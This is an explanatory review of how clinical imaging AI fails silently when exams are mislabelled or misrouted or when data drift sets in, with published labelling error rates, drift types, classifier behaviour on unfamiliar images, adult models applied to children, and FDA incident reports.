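# Silent failure of clinical imaging AI from mislabelled exams and data drift, and the checks used to catch it

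## What does it mean for imaging AI to fail silently?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read medical images. The software is usually a neural network trained on thousands of past scans. It takes in an X-ray, CT scan or MRI scan and returns a result for doctors to use, such as a score for a disease or the outline of an organ. By June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 950 AI devices, 723 of them for radiology, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026).

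Imaging AI soon runs too often for people to select its images by hand. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 in-house algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Automatic rules select the images instead, mostly using labels stored with them. If a label is wrong, or if the images change in character, a model can receive images outside its intended use, meaning the patients, exam types and equipment for which its maker designed it and a regulator authorised it. Often the model then fails silently, which means it returns a wrong or meaningless result in the usual format, with no error message or other sign of a problem.

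### From the doctor's order to the worklist

A doctor orders a chest X-ray for a patient with a cough. The order goes into the department's booking and reporting database, called the radiology information system, which sends it to a list at the X-ray machine. A technologist selects the patient and picks a protocol, a preset that fixes the exposure and image processing for a type of exam, such as a frontal chest X-ray of an adult. The wrong images can already enter at this step if the technologist selects the wrong patient or preset, or adds an abdominal film at the last minute under the chest entry.

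The machine then writes the image file in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the standard file format and communication protocol for medical images. A DICOM file contains the picture and a header, whose named fields, or "tags", record metadata such as body part, view and scanner model. The machine fills many of these fields from the preset rather than the picture, so the abdominal film gets a chest header. Other fields hold free text. Mackenzie, Lewis and Loveland (2023), in *Successes and challenges in extracting information from DICOM image databases*, note that exam and protocol names vary widely even within one organisation, and cite an old error rate of 15% for the body-part field.

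The file goes next to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores images and sends them to radiologists and AI software. All the images from one visit form an exam (in DICOM, a "study"), and each set of images within it is a series. A chest X-ray exam has a frontal view and perhaps one from the side. A CT exam can contain many more kinds of images, so a model can receive the wrong ones even when it receives the right exam. *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization* describes how a single CT exam can include quick positioning images, cross-sections, the same data shown in other planes, and versions that differ in sharpness or in the timing of the contrast dye.

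An orchestrator, the program that matches images to models, now applies its routing rules. For the chest X-ray, a rule might require that the modality is X-ray, the body part is "chest", the view is frontal and the patient is an adult. The system in *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* also checks the images. It runs a fatty-liver model on CT only if the billing code indicates a scan without contrast dye, an image check confirms this, and the exam has a cross-sectional series with a suitable, uniform slice thickness. Rules that rely on tags alone are weaker. A joint statement of five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), warns that DICOM metadata are often not enough for routing, because exam and series names keep changing and headers can be incomplete.

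Finally, the model turns the pixels into a score, say 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a suspicious lung nodule. If the score is above the decision threshold, the output is "nodule suspected"; otherwise it is "no finding". The result returns to PACS, and in some hospitals it also moves the exam up or down the radiologist's worklist, the queue of exams waiting for a reading. The misfiled abdominal film gets a score too, because a network of this type computes a number from any grid of pixels of the right size, whether or not the image shows a chest.

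### Crashes, missing results and wrong results

Cook and colleagues distinguish technical failures, in which the software produces no output, from algorithmic failures, in which it finishes running but its output is unhelpful, such as a region marked in the wrong place. In their log, the two types of failure were discovered in very different ways.

One Mayo model outlines the arteries of the head and neck. It began to fail on scans from new photon-counting CT scanners, which often had larger images and thinner slices than scans from the older machines. The software would run on such a scan for over an hour and then stop without producing an outline. Specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case without the AI outline, against 19 minutes with it. But each failure was visible, because the outline was missing and somebody had to do the work instead, and staff filed reports. The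 team eventually traced the cause and changed the routing rules to stop sending the model oversized scans.

A second model, which maps nerve pathways in the brain from MRI, stopped running. Somebody had changed the description of the relevant MRI series, so the routing rule no longer matched it and the weekly number of runs fell to zero. No program had malfunctioned, so there was no crash to report. A weekly email of run counts and a control chart (a plot over time with limits that signal a change) revealed the problem.

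A wrong result passes both tests because the software finishes and the count looks normal. Mayo's automatic alerts cover technical failures, but finding an algorithmic failure depends on a person looking at the output and objecting. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* roughly quantifies this difference by multiplying each fault's scores for frequency, severity and difficulty of detection. A hardware failure gets 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, while a faulty prediction from a model that does not cope with variation gets 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. Improper input gets only 30, partly because the paper rates it as fairly easy to detect. These scores are judgements, not measurements, and 30 looks too low for a mislabelled exam, because the input is usually checked by its label, which is wrong.

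In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested whether a model's confidence scores can be used to catch its wrong predictions. They use a narrower definition of silent failure, in which the prediction is wrong but the confidence score is high, so nobody sets the case aside. They compared nine ways of scoring confidence on four collections of medical images, measuring roughly the error rate that remains as the least confident cases are discarded step by step. With the simplest score, the network's own top probability, this rate was 15.3% for chest X-rays resembling the training data and 23.1% for chest X-rays from a source left out of training. The best of the other methods reduced the rate for the left-out source to 22.1%. None of the nine reliably prevented silent failures, at least with the image classifiers that were standard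 in 2023.

### Why a false "no finding" draws less attention

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease that a model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it that the model leaves unflagged. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, cite typical values of 0.87 and 0.89 for software that reads chest X-rays. At these rates, 13 of every 100 patients with disease get a false "no finding", and 11 of every 100 without it get a false alarm. Lowering the decision threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

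A false alarm directs the radiologist to a spot on the image. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, a study of tools that look for bleeding in the head, describes these false positives as often easy for a human reader to dismiss. If the alarm does convince the radiologist, the patient goes for another test, and a clean result reveals the mistake. A false "no finding" gives the radiologist no spot to check and prompts no further test. Even researchers can miss such errors. In the same study, two radiologists and all three tools called 3,517 of the 3,902 exams negative, and only the other 385 went to expert review. If all five had missed a bleed, the study would have counted it as a correct negative.

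Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for the habit of treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is well. They imagine a department whose software finds 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. Whenever the software flags something, the radiologist must first write down an independent opinion. The radiologist is not required to do this when the software misses a nodule, and reads the X-ray a little faster. The hospital later records the miss as the radiologist's oversight, without mentioning AI. The argument is plausible, but they have not yet tested it.

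Bernstein and colleagues had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with what the radiologists believed were AI results. The researchers had written the results themselves and made 12 of them wrong. On the four cancers that the sham AI called normal, the radiologists missed 2.7% without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it, depending on how the result was shown. The analysis included only five radiologists, so each percentage is based on about 20 readings. The researchers cite an older mammography study with a similar result. When the software overlooked a cancer, 21% of readers who used it recognised the case, compared with 46% of readers who worked without it.

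False alarms also misled the radiologists. When the sham AI called the eight healthy patients abnormal, unnecessary requests for a follow-up CT rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. The experiment therefore does not show that people scrutinise a "no finding" less than an alarm. The two errors differ mainly in their consequences, because a false alarm leads to a CT that shows no nodule, whereas a patient whose cancer is missed goes home.

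### Three causes

The simplest cause is that the model receives the wrong exam or series, such as an abdomen sent as a chest, a child's exam sent to an adult model, or a CT series with contrast dye when the model needs one without. Whether an exam is "wrong" depends on the model's intended use, and Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology*, point out that manufacturers in many cases do not publish a statement of that use. Such errors can affect one patient at a time without changing the averages. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, class them as "hard" failures because a single odd input can produce a confident and badly wrong answer. Hard failures are sudden, though not necessarily noticeable, while "soft" failures are declines that follow a gradual change in the data.

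Other failures come from acquisition shift, in which the model gets the right exam but the hospital has begun to acquire it differently. A new scanner, a scanner software update or a revised protocol changes the noise, contrast or sharpness of every image from that machine. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* stresses that differences of little importance to an expert can still alter a model's input considerably, so a radiologist may see no reason for concern in the new images. Brady and colleagues mention a breast-screening model whose recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, changed substantially after a software update.

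The patients or their diseases can also change while the equipment stays the same, as when a hospital opens a cancer clinic, the local population ages or a new virus arrives. The effect can be large. When Bungert and colleagues trained a classifier on close-up photographs of skin lesions and tested it on lesion types they had held back, their error measure rose from 0.5% to 49.3%.

### The same changes in symbols

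Write x for an image and y for the diagnosis that belongs to it. A model learns from past pairs of x and y, and the habits it acquires hold only as long as new pairs follow the same pattern. That pattern has parts that can change separately. Guan and colleagues distinguish three:

- A change in p(x), the distribution of images, while each image keeps its meaning (covariate shift). A hospital installs new X-ray detectors and its chest images become less grainy, but a radiologist would give every one of them the same diagnosis as before.
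- A change in p(y), the frequency of each diagnosis, while the disease looks the same on the image (label shift). In a flu epidemic, a larger share of chest X-rays show pneumonia.
- A change in p(y|x), the probability of a diagnosis given the image (concept shift). A new guideline raises the size at which a lung nodule needs follow-up, and an image that used to count as positive now counts as negative.

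Real events combine these kinds of drift. An epidemic of a new disease, for example, changes both how many patients are ill and what a hazy patch on the lung most likely means. A misrouted exam fits none of these categories. A knee X-ray sent to a chest model is outside the range of images the model learned from, so the model has no basis for estimating p(y|x).

A change in disease prevalence, p(y), can do damage even if sensitivity and specificity hold steady. With the earlier sensitivity of 0.87 and specificity of 0.89, a model reading exams from 1,000 patients misses about one case if 1% of them have the disease, and roughly one in 680 of its "no finding" results is false. If 10% have the disease, the model misses 13 cases and one "no finding" in 63 is false, which makes a "no finding" about 11 times as likely to be wrong.

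### Waiting for the true diagnosis

Counting a model's errors requires ground truth, the accepted correct answer for each exam. Bernstein and colleagues had it because they chose patients who had also had a CT within two weeks of the X-ray, with each cancer confirmed by biopsy. In routine care, a patient with a suspicious X-ray goes on to a CT and perhaps a biopsy, but a patient with a "no finding" result usually has neither, so a missed cancer may be discovered months later, at another hospital, or never. This makes sensitivity the harder of the two measures to track, because calculating it requires counting the missed cases.

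Even when hospitals record outcomes, these take time to become known. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in daily use at one large healthcare organisation. Outcomes became known 7 to 30 days after the scan for the system that used CT and MRI, while confirmation took two to eight weeks for one that supported diagnosis from laboratory data. Meanwhile, the imaging system was getting worse, although nobody had altered it. Before deployment, it had a 0.86 probability of scoring a patient who later had a bad outcome above one who did not. After the first six months, that probability had fallen to 0.79.

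Brady and colleagues accept that hospitals cannot calculate sensitivity and specificity in real time, and suggest using the radiologist's final report as a stand-in for ground truth where a comparison is possible. The report is useful for this but may not be independent of the AI's output, since radiologists in Bernstein's study readily followed wrong advice.

Much monitoring therefore does not use the diagnosis. It compares this month's images or scores with those from a period when the model was known to work. Kopanitsa found that simple signals of this sort, such as missing inputs and late-arriving data, were visible before or alongside the decline in performance. The approach can detect a change in p(x), and usually one in p(y) as well, because when disease becomes more common, more images show it. It cannot detect a change in p(y|x) alone. The model calculates its scores from the images,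 so if the images stay the same and only the diagnoses that correspond to them change, the scores stay the same too.

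## How often are imaging exams labelled wrongly?

Most published figures on labelling errors come from researchers who found the errors while collecting images to train or test AI. The reported rates range from well under 1% to about 15%, depending on which label the researchers checked and what they counted as an error.

### Abdominal CT in Boston

In *The Trials and Tribulations of Assembling Large Medical Imaging Datasets*, Magudia, Bridge and colleagues (2021) tried to retrieve one abdominal CT exam for every adult outpatient who had one in 2012 at three affiliated Boston hospitals. A research database gave them a list of 23,186 exams, but some were scans that guided a biopsy or a drain, or scans of bones. The team searched the exam descriptions for words such as "biopsy", "drainage", "ablation" and "bone", and removed the 283 exams (1.2%) that matched.

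That number is a minimum. A keyword search finds a biopsy scan only if the description contains a telltale word, so it would have missed a chest CT with an ordinary abdominal description. The search also covered only exams described as abdominal, so abdominal scans filed under another body part were not counted. The descriptions of the 283 exams did contain the words that identified them, so they were not exactly false. The mistake was to treat a scan of a needle in the liver as an ordinary abdominal CT, and a routing rule that matches only the word "abdomen" would repeat it.

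A larger group of problems involved the accession number, which links an order to its images. A CT of the abdomen and pelvis is one scan, but it could have separate accession numbers for the abdomen, the pelvis and the contrast dye. Some of these numbers existed only for billing and had no images. The images were usually filed under the abdomen's number, but sometimes under the pelvis's, or under the chest's if the patient had a chest scan at the same visit.

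To find the correct accession number, the team searched copies of the PACS databases by patient and date. They kept only CT exams with more than 20 slices and preferred those with "abdomen" as the body part. If they found none, they accepted "pelvis" or "chest", and if that failed, they searched up to four days before or after the date. For 838 exams (3.6%), the accession number found this way differed from the one in the research database. In 24 cases the search still led to an exam without the right images, and the team corrected these by hand. Another 51 exams could not be recovered, for reasons such as mismatched identifiers, corrupted files and, in one case, a test scan with no patient.

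In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, mainly researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, cite the Boston study for a "high frequency of mislabeling errors within CT exams" and call such mislabelling "common". The Boston figures do not support wording that strong. The only exams counted as mislabelled are the 283. The 838 exams with a faulty link between a research database and the archive may have had correctly labelled images. Even together, the two groups make up only 4.8% of the list.

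At Mayo Clinic's volume of more than 10,000 AI runs a week, even a 1.2% rate would mean about 120 unsuitable exams a week. This is an extrapolation, because the 1.2% comes from a retrieval project that did not route exams to a clinical model.

### The 15% figure for body part

Later papers most often repeat a higher and much older figure. Gueld, Kohnen and colleagues (2002), in *Quality of DICOM header information for image categorization*, examined headers from two CT and two MRI scanners at Aachen University Hospital in Germany over four months. In 90 of 580 images (15.5%), a false entry put the image in the wrong category. They repeated the check for one month a year later and found the same problem in 15.3% of 562 images.

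All the errors in the "Body Part Examined" field came from one scanner, built between 1995 and 1999, because the other three left the field blank. If the 580 images included some from those three, the error rate for the older scanner's images was higher than 15.5%. The two periods probably agree closely because staff at one hospital kept using the same presets in the same way.

Later papers quote the 15.3% figure outside this setting. Dratsch, Korenkov and colleagues (2020), in *Practical applications of deep learning*, quote it in a study of plain X-rays, although the Aachen survey included none. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Sequence Identification Using a Metadata Learning Approach* applies what appears to be the same figure to the type of MRI scan, which is a different label from the body part. A radiologist reviewed 58,219 X-rays for the study by Dratsch and colleagues and corrected the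 wrong labels, but they do not report how many needed correcting, which would have given a modern rate.

Wang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) also give "approximately 15%" as a general rate in *Automated Anatomical Identification and Standardization for Medical Images*, but their own small check found no wrong labels. They ran organ-recognition software on 53 CT and MRI scans from public collections, 51 of which had a body-part label. The software agreed with the label on 50 and failed on the last because the image was poor. If 15% of labels were wrong, independently of one another, the chance of all 50 being correct would be about 1 in 3,400. However, public collections are tidier than hospital archives, so this result is weak evidence about routine care.

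### Side views labelled as frontal

For chest X-rays, the view is the label that matters most to a routing rule. In a frontal image, the beam passes through the chest from back to front (PA) or front to back (AP), and in a lateral image it passes from side to side.

Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, checked labels while testing quality-control software for the AIX-COVNET research collaboration, with data from 39 centres in seven countries. Of 22,274 series descriptions, 12,580 (56.5%) named a view. Relying on the description would have misidentified a lateral image as frontal in 364 of those 12,580 cases (2.9%). Because the 12,580 include frontal images, the share of laterals with a wrong description must be higher than 2.9%.

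A much larger audit at Emory University in Atlanta gave a similar result. In *Systematic Detection and Correction of DICOM Label Discrepancies*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the view from the image and applied it to 2,486,502 chest X-rays. It identified 46,512 lateral X-rays labelled as AP, 1.87% of the total. The count depends on the classifier because there were too many images to check by eye, but the classifier had separated the views almost perfectly on test images from another collection.

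Anyone running a model on frontal images needs to know what share of the images labelled frontal are really laterals. Li and colleagues instead give the mislabelled laterals as a share of all images, including those correctly labelled lateral. If half of the images had the AP label, the 46,512 laterals would make up 3.7% of that half.

The Emory team also found a more frequent problem that involved no false label. Almost 16% of the files (397,384) were copies with artificially boosted local contrast, and nothing in the header distinguished them from the originals. A rule based only on the header could therefore send either version to a model.

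### Left and right

Technologists mark the side of a limb X-ray on the image itself with an "L" or "R", using a lead marker in the beam or a digital stamp added later. The file's header also has a field for the side. *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs* (Filice and Frantz, 2019) compared the marks with the header field in 4,619 limb exams at a hospital in Washington, DC. The header field was empty in every image of 694 exams (15%). It contradicted the lead marker in 23 exams (0.5%), which contained 67 of the 15,405 images.

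Filice and Frantz assumed the lead marker was correct, so their comparison could not detect exams in which the marker was wrong. Two audits at a children's hospital in Adelaide checked the markers. In *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use*, Chung, Kumar and colleagues (2020) found that four of 421 images had a marker on the wrong side and four had none. In an earlier audit of 400 images, Barry and colleagues found one wrong marker and 22 missing ones. The counts of wrong markers are too small to show that this error had become more frequent. Chung and colleagues also cite earlier studies with missing-marker rates from 1% to 40.8%.

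### MRI sequences

An MRI exam consists of several sequences, types of scan that make different tissues appear bright. Software that outlines brain tumours may need two or more sequences, each correctly identified. Salome, Sforazzini and colleagues (2023), in *MR-Class*, had experts label 34,956 scans of patients with aggressive brain tumours by eye and compared these labels with the series descriptions. The descriptions failed to identify the sequence properly in 11.4% and 10.6% of scans from two groups of patients at Heidelberg University Hospital, and in 10.7% of scans from a public collection.

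These percentages include blank entries, typing errors and descriptions too vague to be useful, such as "axial", which gives only the direction of the slices. The share of descriptions that were false is therefore lower, but Salome and colleagues do not give it separately. The combined rate also varied by scan type. In the largest group, it was 15.1% for T1-weighted scans, a basic type that shows anatomy, and 6.3% for a specialised type sensitive to blood and iron.

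A program can misclassify a scan even when its name is correct. *Simulated MRI Artifacts* gives the example of a T1-weighted scan that the technician accurately named "Ax T1 Flair". A rule that searches for "Flair" groups it with the FLAIR scans, but FLAIR on its own usually means a different sequence, which darkens fluid in a T2-weighted image.

Labelling by eye is not always a reliable standard either. In a check of Scottish brain scans for *A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data*, human annotators could not identify the sequence type in 12.0% of series, or tell whether the patient had received contrast dye in 14.7%.

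### Contrast phase in CT

A CT scanner can image the liver at several moments after an injection of contrast dye. Rocha, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Contrast phase recognition in liver computer tomography using deep learning*, describe an arterial phase 35 to 45 seconds after the injection, a portal phase at 60 to 75 seconds and a delayed phase at about three minutes. Some liver tumours stand out in only one phase. Rocha and colleagues call the phase information in the header unreliable. Three radiologists compared the written phase with the images in 396 exams for their study, but the paper gives neither the number of disagreements nor an error rate for the header.

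A phase label can also match the scan's timing but not the phase the image shows. *A two-step automatic identification of contrast phases for abdominal CT images* lists differences in patients' circulation among the reasons for inaccurate phase information. If a patient's heart pumps weakly, the dye arrives late. Rocha and colleagues show delayed scans in which the dye had not yet reached the urinary tract. A radiologist would also struggle to tell these from a poor portal scan.

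The closest thing to a measured rate of wrong labels comes from labels that software had already standardized. In *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool*, Tariq, Vernooij and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial program that rewrites inconsistent headers using the existing metadata and the image. The company using it read scans remotely for various institutions, including about 40 hospital groups in Britain's National Health Service. A radiologist in training checked the new labels on 422 X-ray images and 1,503 CT series. Among series with contrast dye, the labelled phase was correct for 280 of 281 abdominal series but only 142 of 171 chest series (83%).

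These results show only how many errors remained after correction, not how many the hospitals had made. They may also understate the remaining errors somewhat, because the reviewer could see the program's label while judging the image.

### Where the errors come from

Many wrong labels come from scanner presets. Gueld and colleagues found that staff often chose a preset meant for another purpose because it gave a better image, then left the preset's body part unchanged in the header. *Automated Classification of Body MRI Sequence Type Using Convolutional Neural Networks* describes headers in which one field reads "MRI Brain" and another "MRI Abdomen". Busy technologists may correct only the fields they need and leave the rest at the preset's defaults. Radiologists can see what the image shows, so nobody has much reason to fix the header later.

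Staff fill in other fields by hand. Reid, Gebre and colleagues (2026) report in *Automatic Classification of Head MR Series* that one exam can contain up to about 40 series, and that operators word the descriptions as they please. Salome and colleagues counted 2,704 different descriptions across their three collections. The 11 radiographers whom Chung and colleagues interviewed about side markers named obstacles including lack of time, infection precautions and difficulties with patients.

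Names also differ between machines. Rocha and colleagues found no consistent naming even among scanners from the same manufacturer, and exams from other hospitals add more variation. When Dratsch and colleagues wanted to use 5,324 X-rays from outside institutions, two radiologists had to label them by hand because the header information was missing, unsuitable for automatic processing or in several languages. Some scans may not fit any of the permitted terms, as Gueld and colleagues judged the standard's list of body parts too imprecise to describe the region on the image.

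Switching computer systems causes another kind of error. In Boston, the research database had added an "A" to every accession number from before one hospital changed its records system, and exports had dropped the leading zeros from patient numbers. The team had to reformat the identifiers of 10,089 exams. The rules for linking images to accession numbers had also changed over the years, and the team needed colleagues who remembered the old systems to work out what had happened. Dates were also unreliable because an emergency scan close to midnight could appear under the next day.

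Research collections can acquire labelling errors that were not in the hospital's records. Anonymisation may alter or remove the description of a sequence, as Kujawa, Fernández‑Patón and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated identification of MRI series using a hierarchical modular machine-learning pipeline*. Tariq and colleagues suspect that anonymisation also explains why 19% of their chest CT series lack body-part labels. A live routing system reads the header before anonymisation, so it would not encounter these errors.

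### Why the rates cannot be pooled

| Study | Images | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magudia and colleagues | Abdominal CT, three Boston hospitals | Biopsy, drainage or bone scan listed as abdominal CT | 283 of 23,186 exams (1.2%) |
| Gueld and colleagues | CT and MRI, one German hospital | False entry that put the image in the wrong category | 90 of 580 images (15.5%) |
| Selby and colleagues | Chest X-rays, 39 centres | Lateral view described as frontal | 364 of 12,580 descriptions that name a view (2.9%) |
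| Li and colleagues | Chest X-rays, Emory University | Lateral view with an AP label | 46,512 of 2,486,502 images (1.9%) |
| Filice and Frantz | Limb X-rays, one US hospital | Header contradicts the lead marker | 23 of 4,619 exams (0.5%) |
| Chung and colleagues | Children's X-rays, one Australian hospital | Marker on the wrong side | 4 of 421 images (1.0%) |
| Salome and colleagues | Brain MRI, Heidelberg and a public collection | Description false, vague or blank | 10.6% to 11.4% of scans |

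An overall error rate calculated from the combined totals would mean little, because the Emory collection accounts for about 97% of the items in the table and would keep the rate close to 1.9% whatever the other studies had found. A simple average of the percentages would give one Aachen scanner as much weight as 39 centres.

Researchers also differ in whether they count exams, images or series, and the choice changes the result even within one study. In Tariq and colleagues' sample, the view label was right on 96% of knee images but on only 91% of knee exams, because a single wrong image makes the whole exam count as wrong. Errors also cluster, because a preset with the wrong body part mislabels every scan made with it. A rate from one department therefore depends heavily on which presets its staff use.

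Missing and false labels affect a model differently. Suppose a routing rule accepts a chest X-ray only if its series description names a frontal view. In the collection that Selby and colleagues examined, this rule would hold back the 9,694 images whose descriptions name no view, and staff could notice the missing results. The rule would also pass the 364 lateral images described as frontal to the model.

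## What does a model do with an exam it was not built for, and has this harmed patients?

A standard image classifier cannot refuse an exam, so if a lateral X-ray labelled as frontal passes the routing rule, the model will analyse it anyway. Depending on the exam, its answer may be slightly less reliable than usual or completely meaningless.

There is much less evidence of harm to patients. US regulators have received hundreds of reports about AI devices, including injuries and a few deaths, but the cases researchers have described in detail include no clear example of a patient injured because an imaging model received the wrong exam.

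### Why a classifier answers anyway

A network trained on chest X-rays labelled either "normal" or "pneumonia" can return only these two classes so, as Zamzmi and colleagues point out, it might put a knee X-ray in one of them. The result can also look certain because of the last step of the calculation.

The network reduces an image to two raw scores, n for "normal" and q for "pneumonia". A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

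probability of pneumonia = e^q / (e^n + e^q)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If a knee X-ray produces the scores n = −5 and q = −2, then e^−5 is about 0.0067 and e^−2 is about 0.1353. The computed probability of pneumonia is therefore 0.1353 / (0.0067 + 0.1353), or about 95%. With a decision threshold of 50%, the software reports pneumonia.

Both scores in this made-up example are low, but the formula depends only on the difference between them, so a chest X-ray with scores of 1 and 4 would get the same 95%. An even split would be the least misleading answer for a knee, but that requires equal scores, and the model was not trained to produce equal scores for knees because its training images did not include any. The 95% is a probability only if we assume that the image shows a chest that is either normal or has pneumonia.

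Software that looks for several diseases often calculates a separate probability for each one, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. A knee X-ray sent to chest software could therefore score low on every disease, and the software would display "no finding", as it does for a healthy chest. Software that outlines organs has a similar limitation because it must assign every pixel to an organ or the background.

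*Machine learning and machine learned prediction in chest X-ray images* (2025), which describes two networks trained to classify X-rays as normal or pneumonia, warns that a correct answer can be misleading. A model may identify pneumonia with high confidence from printed text or another irrelevant part of the image, without using the lungs.

Newer models that write free text could in principle reply that the image shows a knee, because they are not confined to two classes. But they have no built-in measure of confidence. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one developed for its X-ray model, based partly on the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input. The report warns that the raw figure is too high, because a few parts with little content attract attention whatever the image shows. This inflation is worst when the answer draws least on the image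 and the question, so an irrelevant image could plausibly produce a high figure. In the report's example of a real lung mass, correcting for the inflation reduced the confidence from 0.81 to 0.79. The measure is not yet calibrated, so 0.79 does not mean a 79% chance of being right.

### Meaningless answers and modest losses

A pneumonia score for an image of a knee is meaningless because no value would be correct. A chest X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital is a milder problem. The score still has a meaning, but it is wrong more often than the developer's tests suggested. Stogiannos and colleagues cite performance losses of up to 24% when researchers tested radiology AI on outside data.

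Average accuracy is a poor guide to the first kind of error. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* illustrates this with BoneXpert, a program that estimates the maturity of a child's skeleton from a hand X-ray. If one error in a test set of 200 images grew from four months to two years, the average error would rise by only 2.4%, although the result for that child would be badly wrong. A measure that squares the errors, and so gives more weight to large ones, would rise by 4.8%.

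BoneXpert's developers designed it to reject images outside its limits rather than return a result for every image. They report that this keeps large errors very rare and that the software rejects no more than 0.4% of images.

The skin-lesion classifier that Bungert and colleagues tested did badly on unfamiliar types of lesion. Changes that leave the subject of the image intact can also cause errors. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* used altered photographs to test networks that had classified melanoma as well as dermatologists did. Simple changes such as rotation led to false positive or false negative predictions for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test collection. Radiology models are trained with different amounts of rotation, so these percentages do not apply to sideways X-rays.

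Mårtensson and colleagues studied this problem in brain MRI in 2020. According to a summary by Zamzmi and colleagues, the models worked on scans from patients and protocols similar to those in training, but performed substantially worse on scans from clinical groups with different contrast between tissues.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) examined how such errors arise by testing two standard networks, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, on chest X-rays from a different collection than the one used for training. One task was to find pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Heat maps showed which parts of the image most influenced DenseNet's confident answers. The upper right lung had the most influence both when the network correctly found a pneumothorax and when it raised a false alarm. When it missed one, the influence shifted towards the edges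 of the image, away from the lungs.

One explanation is that DenseNet had partly learned where pneumothorax tended to appear in the original collection, though heat maps are only indirect evidence of what a network has learned. The network that scored higher on the familiar images scored lower on the unfamiliar ones. A hospital that chose between them in the usual way, by their performance on the developer's own test data, would therefore have picked the worse one for the new images.

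### Children's exams and adult models

The best-studied case of an exam outside a model's intended use is a child's exam sent to an adult model, which can happen when a routing rule does not check age. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies that had applied adult models to children without retraining. In 18 of the 20, the models performed worse on children than on adults.

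Performance fell most in finding lung nodules on CT, where sensitivity was 68% to 100% in adults and 26% to 68% in children. Several models that outline organs lost more than 0.10 on the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with an expert's outline to 1 for a perfect match. Children aged two or under had the worst results in every type of task.

These ranges show the loss can be severe, but they do not give a typical figure. Laborie and colleagues did not pool the results because the tasks and measures differed too much. Some studies also tested the same groups of children, and many drew on a single hospital or an unusual group of patients.

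A child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so doctors use a higher limit when deciding whether a child's heart is enlarged. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) based an experiment on this difference in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*. They used four collections of mainly adult chest X-rays from Vietnam, Spain and the United States to train networks to recognise an enlarged heart. They set each decision threshold to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity on images from the same collection. Then they ran the networks on X-rays of healthy adults and of healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a Vietnamese hospital.

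Every child was healthy, so every "enlarged heart" was a false alarm. False alarms were more common in younger children, with a correlation of −0.928 between age and the false-positive rate. The pattern held whichever collection the team had used for training, and there was no consistent trend with age among the healthy adults. The correlation shows how steadily the rate rose towards the youngest children, but not how high it was, because the team had first rescaled the rates for each network.

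Adjusting the contrast of the children's images to resemble the adult ones did not solve the problem, probably because the networks were measuring the heart correctly but applying the adult standard. The same proportions that are a sign of disease in an adult are normal in an infant, so p(y|x) differs between the two groups.

Other models lose much less performance. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial product for adults, on children's chest X-rays from routine care. The researchers judged its overall performance clinically acceptable, though it did better at ages 7 to 14 than at ages 2 to 6. They suspect the software sometimes mistook the thymus, a gland that is large in young children, for an enlarged heart. It may also have mistaken the prominent lung vessels of children lying on their backs for fluid.

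A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model trained on adults will work on children, or that it will fail. Product labels often do not settle the question. Laborie and colleagues cite a review in which only four of 213 regulated radiology AI devices were clearly labelled for use in children, while most had missing or unclear information. They also note that the American College of Radiology publicly warned in 2022 that triage tools trained on adults could move important findings in children down the worklist and delay their care.

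### What the incident reports contain

The main US record of such problems is MAUDE, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) public database of medical device incidents. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain incidents, and patients and staff can report voluntarily.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. A patient was harmed in 43 of them (16%), and somebody intervened in time in another 11 (4%). Most of the rest described hazards that could have caused harm in other circumstances.

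Problems with acquiring data accounted for 218 of the 266 reports (82%). In 203 of the 218, the device had captured no data, so the 82% figure is not strong evidence about bad input. Most of the 203 were mechanical or electrical faults, such as a scanner arm that moved by itself or a machine that would not switch on. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

The device had acquired data containing errors in only 15 reports (6%). Some of the images were cut off or contained artefacts, and in others a known lesion or the contrast dye was barely visible. These images were flawed but of the right kind, so they are not examples of misrouting.

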